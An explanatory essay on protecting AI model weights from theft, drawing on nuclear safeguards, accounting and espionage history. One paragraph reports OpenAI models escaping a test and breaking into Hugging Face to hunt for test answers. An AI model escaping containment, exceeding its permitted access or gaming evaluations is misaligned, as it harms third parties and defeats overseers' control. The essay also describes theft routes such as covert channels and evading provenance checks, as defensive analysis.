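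The nuclear remedy applies more directly to an insider who would carry a copy out. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a worker who takes uranium metal from a storeroom during a break and smuggles it out of the building with a routine sample. The protection rating rises from "low" to "very high" once the storeroom requires two people, its gate requires two badges and a separate team carries the samples. Anthropic likewise requires two people to authorise access to weights and restricts which software can run on staff computers. Two-person rules work for files much as they do for metal, provided the second person pays attention to what the first is doing.

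A stricter approach is to remove the outbound network route altogether. A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. If the only link to a system is a diode pointing inwards, no data can leave over the network, however long an attacker has. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole sites built on this principle, which would only run trained models for users. The parts of each site would be strictly separated, with one-way links and mathematically checked rules for how data moves between them. RAND wants these sites to meet SL5, its top security level.

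A site that answers questions has to send the answers out, so one-way links can't close every exit. They can leave only a few narrow exits that engineers can check carefully, which is probably why the design also needs the separation and the checked rules. RAND says developers could build these sites now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes. It considers the sites unsuitable for general use because of their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

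Fixed software would seriously constrain a company that releases new models every few months and changes how it runs them in between. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted a standard for the same security level, say that frontier development needs data centre standards that allow for productivity and updates. The two positions are compatible if the sealed sites hold finished models for a few sensitive customers. But the weights that researchers are still training and testing would then remain somewhere less secure, and a thief would presumably go there.

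### Making the stolen file useless

Another approach is to accept that the file may be stolen but keep it encrypted, so that the thief also needs the key. Developers can release the key only to approved hardware, after verifying what the hardware is and what software it is running. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that a company called OPAQUE has published a specification for doing this when a developer's weights run on somebody else's machines. The article says that developers otherwise have no technical way to enforce a contract about how their weights are used once the weights leave their own data centres.

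The program that needs to run the model asks a key server for a single-use challenge. The processor, and where necessary the graphics chip, produces a signed statement that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running program. The server checks that the signatures are valid and have not been revoked, that the statement is fresh, and that the measurement matches the expected value. If every check passes, and only then, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. The developer can withdraw access later if conditions change.

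Withdrawing access to the decryption key is the nearest equivalent to recovering stolen plutonium, but it only works on machines that must fetch the key again. It doesn't protect weights that someone has already copied out in decrypted form, and the weights must be decrypted inside the chip for the model to run.

Encryption splits the asset into a large file and a tiny key. An egress limit that delays the theft of a terabyte by 93 days would delay the theft of a typical 256-bit key by about a quarter of a millisecond. The size of encrypted weights therefore no longer protects them, and their security depends on the key staying inside the hardware. Help Net Security cautions that a valid signature cannot show whether the signing key is still in the approved chip or an attacker has extracted it, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this type. The public test suite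 has 91 checks, but they run on synthetic evidence and skip the graphics chip's cryptographic checks, so a pass confirms the logic but gives little information about any particular machine. OPAQUE says that it has run the exchange on real hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, who also treated this kind of protection as unfinished work. They ranked confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the chip while it is in use, fourth in importance among the field's priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that some of its researchers work for companies that sell AI security services. Those companies mainly do testing, auditing and monitoring, so their interests are less likely to have influenced the ranking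 of hardware.

A developer could combine these measures by encrypting the weights, holding the key in hardware and limiting egress. A thief who defeated the hardware and decrypted the weights inside the company would still have to send a large file out slowly. The combination is stronger than any one measure as long as a single break-in doesn't defeat them all, for example by giving the attacker control of both the key server and the traffic monitor.

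### Losing abilities without losing the weights

All of these measures protect the file, but a rival can copy some of what a model does without obtaining the file. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, deals with foreign developers who do it without permission, through false accounts or by getting round regional restrictions. They may train directly on the answers, collect the model's step-by-step reasoning, or have the model clean their own data or grade another model's work.

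Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated this at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract a model's reasoning. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

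Lambert's estimate comes to 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes at roughly four bytes of text per token, about as much data as the weights of a large model. That text left through the service as answers, so a limit on unusual traffic from the weights' storage would not block it. The nuclear calculation does not work here either. The user crosses no barrier and there is no moment at which the theft is complete, so there is no critical detection point. The developer can close a suspicious account, but CNAS reports that the organisers replace each closed account immediately. Some customers also reach models through cloud companies that promise not to share their prompts with the developer, so the developer sees only some of the prompts.

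A nuclear plant has no equivalent problem, because its customers get no closer to a bomb by buying electricity.

Distillation is still a lesser loss than weight theft in most respects. The distiller needs its own model and the computing power to train it, and ends up with an approximation that has some of the original's abilities, whereas a weight thief gets the original. Losses from distillation also build up gradually, so closing accounts halfway through a campaign limits them. Stopping a weight transfer halfway may prevent the loss entirely or only postpone it.

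How much distillation helps is uncertain. As evidence that it does, CNAS cites the effort these companies put in, remarks by Chinese researchers, and limited tests in which distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks. It acknowledges that measuring the gain properly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the data nor the money. It also says that the tokens taken, even when split three ways, exceed DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". By its own figures, each company's share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens against an estimated 6.4 billion. That is 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to several. The counts of exchanges come from the companies whose models were distilled, which have a commercial interest in strong action but also have the logs.

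In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) and quoted by CNAS, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy reported "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities, mostly in China. The office also previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold those responsible to account. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill with similar aims. Both measures make deterring distillation a job for governments, which makes sense because a developer cannot stop it completely without closing its service.

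A design basis threat for weights should therefore leave distillation to a separate standard, because a developer could stop every theft of the file and still lose abilities through distillation. The nuclear timing rule carries over to the file if delay is measured as the time needed to send whatever the thief still lacks. On every route out of every place that holds a readable copy, sending it must take longer than detecting the transfer and cutting it off. The key needs a separate rule because it is too small to delay. Recovery does not carry over because nobody can reliably recover a copy once it has left, so a standard should give no credit for a response after that point.

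## Noticing that a theft has happened

Nuclear sites use both alarms and material accounting, the regular check of stock against records, to detect theft. If a thief gets past every sensor, the shortage may still show up at the next stocktake. The IAEA checks these accounts as part of its safeguards, the inspections that verify whether states are keeping nuclear material in peaceful use.

### How the accounts work

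A site draws up a balance for each part of the plant from one stocktake to the next. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms gives the equation, which in plain words is:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that appears in the records but that the stocktake did not find. If a plant holds only items that staff can count, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Staff at a plant that processes powders or liquids expect a nonzero MUF, because measurements have errors and some material collects in pipes and ducts.

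Suppose a plant starts with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60, ships 60 and finds 119 at the end. Its MUF is 120 + 60 − 60 − 119 = 1 kilogram. If each of the four figures has a typical error of 0.5 percent, the errors are about 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 kilograms. Independent errors combine like this:

√(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.95 kilograms

The missing kilogram is about the size of the normal error, so it is hardly evidence of theft. The plant therefore needs an alarm level, which would be about 2.2 kilograms here if it accepted a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the IAEA's example of an acceptable rate. A real loss of 1 kilogram would then set off the alarm about 10 percent of the time, a loss of 3 kilograms about 80 percent of the time, and a loss of 8 kilograms almost always. Eight kilograms is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount someone might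 be able to make a nuclear explosive from.

Theft is harder to detect at larger plants. With ten times as much material and the same percentage errors, the alarm level rises to about 22 kilograms, and a theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm only about 7 percent of the time.

Adding up the balances over several periods can reveal a thief who takes a little in each. One period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so errors in the stocktakes between periods cancel out. If a thief takes 1 kilogram from the smaller plant in each of eight periods, the total shortage is 8 kilograms, while the error in the total is only about 1.5 kilograms, as long as the errors in receipts and shipments are independent. The thief could escape notice in most single periods but almost certainly not over all eight.

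The accounts also have to show a loss quickly. The IAEA bases its detection time goals on how long it would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming the necessary factories already exist. The table compares the IAEA's 2022 estimates of that time with the goals in its 2001 glossary.

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Time goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
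| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

These goals are for catching a state, and the IAEA may relax them where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. They are also approximate, since a month is too long for metal. But they show how a time limit for detecting the theft of weights might work. A thief who already has suitable computers has almost nothing to convert and could be running the model within hours or days, so a monthly stocktake would be too late even if it could detect the theft.

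An inventory balance could not detect the theft of a model by copying. Suppose a developer has 12 authorised copies, makes 5 more, deletes 3 and finds 14 at the end. The balance is 12 + 5 − 3 − 14 = 0. If a thief had copied the file over the network during that period, the developer would still find 14 copies and the balance would still be zero. More accurate measurement wouldn't help, because the original is still there.

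However, an intruder might make a working copy on the company's storage before sending it out, and fail to delete it. The stocktake would then find 15 copies, and the balance would be −1. The IAEA describes a negative balance as a gain of material, which in a plant usually suggests a mistake in the books. In a register of weights, a gain would be more worrying than a loss, because the extra copy could be an intruder's.

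### Uranium that the accounts missed

Nuclear material accounting can also miss a theft. In 1992, the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow, did not notice the theft of about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Potter and Sokova (2002) count this as the first nuclear trafficking case in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of weapons.

The thief was Leonid Smirnov, an engineer who weighed the uranium and kept the records for it. In a 1996 interview with the American documentary programme Frontline, he said he filled small vials while his colleagues were on smoking breaks and carried them home in his pocket. The laboratory allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3 percent. By working neatly and wasting less than that, he could take about 1 percent a month, and he ended up with 1,538 grams on his balcony. The police found the uranium only because, on the day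 he set out to sell it, Smirnov met some neighbours at the railway station whom officers had come to arrest for stealing batteries.

Camp, a Sandia analyst who reviewed the case for security staff, puts the number of removals at 25 to 30 and the total at 1 percent of the plant's material in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. That implies the plant had about 150 kilograms and its 3 percent allowance was about 4.5 kilograms, three times what Smirnov took. The IAEA's usual standard would not have helped either, since it defines a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and Smirnov had about 1.4.

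Mytsykov, an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, also blamed poor accounting, along with lenient guards, for Smirnov's theft (*Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, 1995). A 1994 review found that the plant still measured its enriched uranium only at the end of the production process and kept the product in unmarked containers. The normal loss at another plant, Mayak, ranged from 0.08 to 0.85 percent, or 0.8 to 8.5 kilograms per tonne.

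The Luch case weakens the contrast between uranium and weights but doesn't remove it. The records can balance after either kind of theft, but the stolen uranium had left the plant, and careful measurement of the waste would have found less uranium there than the records implied. A radiation detector at the gate would probably have found it sooner, and Camp thinks that requiring two people to work together could have exposed or prevented the theft. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so even a careful count of the developer's copies would show none missing.

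Two of the plant's mistakes could easily happen at an AI company. Smirnov kept the records that should have exposed him, and an engineer with access to weights might likewise control the access logs. Smirnov also knew from the plant's loss allowance how much he could safely take. A thief at an AI company could similarly hide a theft within any unexplained difference that the company routinely tolerates.

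### What a developer could count instead

A developer could keep accounts of other things, such as copies, decryption keys, access to the weights and outgoing data. The scheme below extrapolates from nuclear accounting and is not an established method.

The simplest way to account for model weights is to keep a register of authorised copies, listing each one's location, purpose and approver, and a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Software can scan the company's machines for copies missing from the register. This would find a forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop or an intruder's working copy, if the scan covers that machine. The fingerprint changes if someone trains the model further or stores it at lower precision, so the scan should also look for very large files that nobody can explain. The scan would still miss a thief who sends the weights straight out of the company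 without saving a copy first.

If the developer encrypts the weights, it can compare the number of keys its key server releases with the number of machines that start the model. If 400 machines start the model in a day, the server should release 400 keys, and any extra release needs an explanation. The expected difference is zero, as it is for countable nuclear items. But a thief who breaks into one of the 400 machines after it has received its key does not change the count. This check also works only as long as keys stay inside the hardware.

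Accounting for access to the stored weights is closer to accounting for bulk material. If 20 machines each load a one-terabyte model once in a day, the storage system should send out 20 terabytes. A twenty-first terabyte could be a theft or a machine that restarted and loaded the model again. This accounting would not detect a researcher who loads the model legitimately and then copies it elsewhere. The IAEA lists falsified records among the ways of hiding a diversion, so a separate team should hold the logs on a system that lets people add entries but not change them.

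Data leaving the network is the most useful thing to count, because a copy of the weights sent out this way has to cross the network's boundary. The developer can measure all outgoing data and subtract everything it can explain, such as answers to customers and backups. The unexplained remainder is the nearest equivalent to material unaccounted for (MUF). Suppose the known traffic is one terabyte a day and the daily count has a random error of 1 percent, or 10 gigabytes. A thief who sends out a one-terabyte model evenly over 90 days adds about 11 gigabytes a day, which is hard to distinguish from the daily error. Over the 90 days, however, the random errors largely cancel, leaving an error of about 95 gigabytes in the total, so the extra terabyte is obvious.

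That works only if the errors are random. If the count is always 1 percent too high, the error builds up to 0.9 terabytes in 90 days, almost the size of the model, and the developer cannot tell a theft from a miscount. An egress limit helps because it caps traffic whether or not anyone can explain it.

The count also has to cover every route out of the data centre. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, lists the main network, the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, and covert channels as possible routes for the weights. A thief could also disguise pieces of the weights as the model's answers to a customer account, so that the traffic seemed accounted for. To catch this, the developer would have to compare the amount of text the model generated with the amount of data that left.

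The developer would also need a lower false-alarm rate than a nuclear plant. If each balance has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, monthly balances produce one in about eight years, but daily balances produce three or four a year. Daily balances on 50 systems would produce about 180 a year, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Recognising a stolen model

If the developer's records show no theft, the stolen model may still expose the thief. In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released a free toolkit for testing whether two models share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes it as a tool for companies that download models from public repositories and don't know what they are running.

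The kit first compares the design of the two models. If that is inconclusive, it compares their weights in five ways. The first two compare the arrangement and size of the lists of numbers that represent words, which a model learns in training. The third compares small layers that keep the model's internal values in range and change little in later training. The fourth compares how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer. The fifth compares a sample of the weights directly, since separately trained models show almost no correlation. The kit combines the results into a single score between 0 and 1.

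Someone investigating a theft could not rely on the first step, because models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use many of the same building blocks. The weights are much better evidence. Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. The kit identified every related pair in which someone had only trained the model further, stored it at lower precision or adjusted its behaviour, the changes a thief is most likely to make. By the published rates, its four errors were three related pairs it missed and one unrelated pair it wrongly matched.

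One false match in 56 is good for comparing two particular models but poor for a wide search. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so searching all of them for relatives of one stolen model would wrongly flag about 36,000 at that rate. The real rate may be lower because Cisco deliberately included some difficult pairs, but a single false match is too little data to estimate it well. A developer could use the kit to list suspects and then examine each one more closely.

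A thief could also evade the kit. The kit's mistakes involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one half as wide. Changing a stolen model this much would remove some of its ability but might make its origin impossible to prove.

The kit's main limitation is that it needs the weights of both models. The developer has its own, but it can get the suspect's only if the thief has published them or the police have seized a machine. If the thief offers the model as an online service, an investigator sees only its answers. Similarity to the original's answers would be weak evidence of theft, because a rival's model distilled from the original would show it too. If the thief runs the model privately, as an intelligence service probably would, there is nothing to test. Provenance tests therefore mainly catch people who steal a model to publish or sell it, and are least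 useful against intelligence services, the attackers that developers have most reason to fear.

### The public record

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, reported no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. A brief news search found none made public since then, but it could have missed one. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND counted do not necessarily contradict this, since a leak by someone who was allowed to have the weights may not count as theft. Those leaks became known because copies appeared in public, which is the easiest kind of loss to notice.

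According to IAPS, OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023 and did not notify the authorities, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. By published accounts, the breach did not involve weights, but the government had no chance to check OpenAI's judgment about the attacker against its own intelligence. IAPS noted that most AI companies were not then required to report such incidents, and it recommended that companies and governments share information about breaches and near misses.

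OpenAI acted differently in July 2026, when its own models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the company said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The reported losses were internal datasets and user credentials, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes, and the models were looking for test answers, not weights. Hugging Face noticed "a swarm of tens of thousands of automated actions" and at first could attribute the attack only to some outside AI agent. A careful thief would be far less conspicuous, so this case is weak evidence that companies would notice a theft of weights.

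*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways for the US government to learn of a theft sooner, including regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors inside the companies, modelled on the inspectors who work at nuclear plants. These measures would make it harder for a company to hide a theft, but would not help it notice one. Learning of a theft late is still useful, because the developer can close the route the thief used before they return for the next model, and the government can prepare for the possibility that a rival state or a criminal group has the current one.

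### How little silence proves

A lack of known thefts is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed them. Suppose thefts happen at an average rate of λ per developer-year, meaning one company holding frontier weights for one year. Let *q* be the chance that anyone notices a particular theft and *T* the number of developer-years. The expected number of noticed thefts is then λ × *q* × *T*. If thefts happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of noticing none at all is:

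e^(−λ*qT*)

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is:

λ = 3 ÷ (*q* × *T*)

If there have been no known thefts in 10 developer-years and someone would have noticed every theft, the upper bound on the theft rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 per developer-year. If each theft has only a 30 percent chance of being noticed, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (10 × 0.3) = 1 per developer-year. Ten thefts in those 10 developer-years would then be barely consistent with having no known thefts. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chance of noticing a theft.

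The public knows of fewer thefts than the companies do. If a company notices 30 percent of thefts and discloses half of those, 15 percent become public. The table shows the bound after 10 developer-years without a publicly known theft.

| Chance that a theft becomes known | Upper bound on thefts per developer-year |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.3 |
| 30 percent | 1 |
| 15 percent | 2 |
| 5 percent | 6 |

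The true rate could be anywhere below the upper bound, including zero. There is some weak evidence that it is low. Chinese developers reportedly put a great deal of effort into distilling Claude through false accounts, which they would have had little reason to do if they already had its weights. But a state that had stolen the weights might not share them with its companies.

The formula also assumes that people notice a theft at once or never. If it can take years to discover an intruder, the most recent developer-years provide very little evidence, because thefts in them may still come to light. Waiting for more evidence is also slow. With a 30 percent chance of noticing each theft, it would take 100 developer-years without a known theft to bring the bound down to 0.1 a year.

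Nuclear thefts can also go unnoticed, as Smirnov's sale of stolen uranium probably would have if his neighbours had not stolen batteries. But the IAEA can calculate the probability that its accounting checks will detect a loss of a given size, and it plans inspections around that probability. Its 2001 glossary lists 90 percent for a high level of assurance and 20 percent for a low one. When inspectors find nothing missing, they therefore know roughly how much confidence to place in that result.

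Developers could estimate their chance of noticing a theft by staging some. A test team would hide a dummy file the size of a model among the real ones and try to get it out by different routes without warning the people who monitor the network. If the monitors noticed 6 of 20 attempts, the best estimate would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 12 to 54 percent. After 10 developer-years with no noticed thefts, the upper bound on the theft rate could then be from about 0.55 to 2.5 per developer-year. The chance of noticing the strongest attackers would probably be lower, since they may know methods that the test team does not.

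Counting the stock does not reveal a theft of weights, but developers can still adopt the nuclear practice of stating in advance how large a loss must be detected, how quickly, and with what probability. A design basis threat for weights should set these requirements for monitoring outgoing data and use staged thefts to test whether they are met. Until developers publish the results of such tests, officials should rely very little on the absence of publicly reported thefts when deciding how strong an attacker to plan for.

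## What the protection of nuclear weapon secrets shows

Nuclear states also guard their weapon designs, which a thief can copy. A spy who photographs a blueprint leaves the original in place, so counting the documents doesn't reveal the theft, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Model weights pose the same problems, so weapon designs seem a closer comparison than plutonium.

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons disagree about what weights correspond to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and treats weights as sensitive information to keep from terrorists and small hostile states. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos, and the technical breakthroughs behind a model to the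 blueprints. Each comparison is partly right, because weights are as easy to copy as a design, but whoever has them already has the finished product.

### How the United States guards weapon designs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of nuclear material for them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Because the definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, it is commonly read to mean that a bomb design a private citizen works out at home is classified from the moment it exists. No comparable US law appears to cover model weights.

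The U.S. Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), approved in August, sets the current rules for the weapons part of this data. A reader needs both a clearance and a need to know, which is a decision that the person requires the information for an authorised government task. To read secret design data, the department's staff need its higher clearance, Q, rather than the lower one, L. Documents that reveal how a bomb works or how its components are designed also carry the label Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information.

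Some data has further protection under three active categories called Sigmas. Sigma 14 covers weaknesses that could let someone set off a US weapon without authority or stop its authorised use, Sigma 15 covers the systems that prevent unauthorised use, and Sigma 20 covers crude, improvised bombs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets the rules for Sigma 14 and 15. Each reader must be personally authorised and have a specific need for the item. Documents must be kept in an approved container or vault, or under the constant control of an authorised person. Staff must check a recipient's authorisation before sending anything, and must destroy surplus copies as soon as practical.

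Until August, another category, Sigma 18, included complete weapon designs and the computer codes used to design weapons. With this information, another country could have built a credible weapon without nuclear testing or with minimal research. Sigma 18 was probably the nuclear category most similar to model weights, and the department abolished it without giving a reason in the order. Complete designs are still Restricted Data, so the rules on clearance and need to know still apply.

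Neither order describes an attacker. The department lists measures, and a site complies by carrying them out. A classified policy on graded protection, which the first order cites, may describe attackers. But the public rules are less like a design basis threat than like the IAEA's simpler approach for lesser hazards, in which the state tells operators what to install. The United States therefore seems to rely heavily on fixed rules about who may see and hold a copy of nuclear weapon secrets, the asset that most resembles model weights.

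### Leaks that took years to surface

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. He had clearance to work on the British bomb project from 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history article, and he offered its secrets to the Soviet Union late that year. At Los Alamos he gave the Soviets the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he later called the worst of it. He last handed over information in February or March 1949, according to his own statement in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*.

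MI5, Britain's security service, reviewed Fuchs's record after the war, including allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* explains that he was discovered only because American codebreakers deciphered Soviet messages, some of which reported his meetings with a courier. By 1949 investigators were sure he was the spy. They then intercepted his letters and telephone calls, and again found nothing. The British could not use the deciphered messages in court without exposing the codebreaking, so they needed a confession, which he gave in January 1950.

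That confession is also the main record of what he took. MI5 calls it "somewhat partial" because Fuchs consistently refused to discuss some of his work as a spy. He said he began holding some information back from the Soviets while at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory where he worked after the war, but found it difficult to say exactly when or how. The extent of the loss was therefore never fully settled.

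Like Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. He contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, and the FBI learned of it in the early 1950s. According to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history on the website of OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, Hall admitted nothing under questioning. The government would not reveal its codebreaking to convict him, so it dropped the matter, and the public learned about him only in the mid-1990s. Some Soviet sources are still known only by codename.

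Historians confirmed another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, though an informant had exposed him to the FBI in 1955. In *The fourth atomic spy*, Los Alamos historians Carr and McGehee (2021) compare what he and Fuchs could have given away. Seborer was a technician who probably knew a good deal about the circuit that fired the detonators and much less about the rest of the bomb. Fuchs knew as much as anyone because he had helped to design it. Dividing up the information limited what Seborer could betray but not what Fuchs could, because Fuchs needed the information for his work.

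Wartime secrecy worked against some opponents. No German or Japanese spy got into the Manhattan Project, and the FBI caught several scientists who were passing information to the Soviets or were suspected of it. OSTI attributes the success of Soviet spying mainly to the number of people in Britain and America who sympathised with communism, many of whom volunteered.

### The W88 and the Cox Report

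The W88 is a compact US warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles. In 1995, US intelligence obtained a secret 1988 Chinese document that contained similar designs. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that investigators suspected the information had leaked from Los Alamos between 1984 and 1988. The document came from a Chinese man who approached the CIA unprompted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports that the CIA came to believe he worked for Chinese intelligence. If so, the United States learned of the loss because China chose to reveal it.

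The FBI focused on one Los Alamos scientist, the Taiwan-born Wen Ho Lee, but never charged him with espionage. Prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. He was in jail until September 2000, when he pleaded guilty to one count, for copying computer files. The judge apologised to him. By then the FBI had widened its inquiry because it had concentrated too narrowly on one laboratory and one man. The inquiry later shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors.

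In May 1999, a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published the declassified version of its report, which its five Republicans and four Democrats had approved unanimously. The Cox Report claimed that China had stolen design information on the W88 and six other warheads, and that this put China's knowledge on a par with America's. John Spratt, one of the committee's Democrats, called the second claim "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

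Academic critics Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) went further in *The Cox Committee Report*. They objected that the committee offered no information tracing China's weapons to American sources and never made clear how much China had learned by itself or from published work. They thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, which China had stopped in 1996. Some of the critics had ties to the laboratories under attack, and they could not see the committee's classified evidence. But their main point matches the official findings. The intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained secrets by espionage, which had "probably accelerated" its programme. A review under Admiral David Jeremiah could not determine how much China had obtained, or even whether it had any blueprints.

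The table sets out how long each loss went unnoticed, counting from the years when the information probably left.

| Case | When the information left | When officials found out | Years unnoticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 to 1949 | 1949 | Up to 8 | Deciphered Soviet messages |
| Hall | From late 1944 | Early 1950s | At least 5 | Deciphered Soviet messages |
| Seborer | Probably 1944 to 1946 | 1955 | 9 to 11 | An informant |
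| W88 | Perhaps 1984 to 1988 | 1995 | 7 to 11 | A Chinese document |

These losses came to light through the other side's messages, papers or associates, not through counting documents. Because these are only the cases that were discovered, they can't show how often leaks go unnoticed for good. If thefts of weights by intelligence services took as long to discover, a theft from 2023 might not come to light until the 2030s.

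As in Hall's case, a government that learns of a theft by reading a rival's messages has a strong reason to keep quiet, because acting on the knowledge could reveal that it can read them. It might therefore not tell an AI company that its weights had been stolen.

The extent of a loss should be easier to determine for model weights than for weapon designs. Design knowledge comes in fragments, any of which may help a rival, and it is hard to tell stolen ideas from the rival's own. A model is one file, and a thief who has only a tenth of it cannot run it. If the records of outgoing data are reliable, a developer can work out whether the whole file could have left. Without such records, the developer could not determine the extent of the loss, just as Jeremiah's panel could not.

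### Where the comparison fails

Weapon designers can lock a blueprint away between uses, but an AI company earns money from a model only while the weights are loaded on many machines serving customers. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance a year of getting the weights out of any one machine. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing the weights from at least one of 1,000 machines would be about 63 percent a year. Machines in a data centre are nearly identical, so the real chance may be much lower, but a single flaw could also expose all of them at once.

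Customers also send requests to those machines from outside. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Cryptographers know from decades of experience that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but AI developers have no comparable experience with model weights. Researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model by querying it.

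Stealing a weapon design is also not enough to get a weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test, and the device was virtually identical to the American one. OSTI estimates that espionage sped this up by at least 12 to 18 months, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium and build the bomb. The scarcity of nuclear material therefore gives a second line of defence if the secrets leak.

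The need for chips holds back a thief of model weights much less than the need for uranium holds back a thief of weapon designs. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them holds about 1.1 terabytes. That is just enough for a model the size of Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter, but it leaves little memory for running the model, so a thief might need two servers. Serving millions of users or running thousands of copies takes far more servers. Chips therefore limit how widely a thief can use the model much more than whether the thief can use it at all. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chip shipments and stocks, which would make controls on chips a little more like those on uranium. But companies buy the same chips for many ordinary purposes, and a thief can rent or share them.

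Weights are easier to protect than bomb designs in one respect. A physicist who works on a bomb has to read the design and can remember it afterwards. A researcher can use a model without being able to read its weights, and nobody can memorise a terabyte of data. Nevo said that most work in AI labs would not require direct read access to the full weights of a frontier model. A company could therefore apply the need-to-know rule more strictly to weights than the Department of Energy can to designs. The ideas behind a model are more like Fuchs's knowledge of the bomb, because the people who work with them can remember them.

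### What carries over, and at what cost

The need-to-know rule applies best to model weights. A developer can separate permission to use a model from permission to copy it, and let very few people copy it. The rule that a sender must check the recipient first also works for files, if the key server described earlier releases keys only to approved machines. Destroying surplus copies works for old versions and for models still in testing. For a model on sale, the developer can only keep the number of readable copies as low as customer demand allows. Keeping every copy in a vault or under constant watch doesn't work for any model that serves the public.

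AI companies can adopt a version of security clearances by vetting staff, but they can't search government files or threaten a leaker with prison for betraying official secrets. AI Frontiers reports that government checks can take months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, many of whom might not pass. Clearances would delay or exclude far fewer people if only the few who can copy weights needed them. Passing vetting is weak evidence of loyalty, since Fuchs passed it. The Lee case shows how much harm investigators can do when they settle on one suspect too early, a serious risk in companies with many foreign-born staff.

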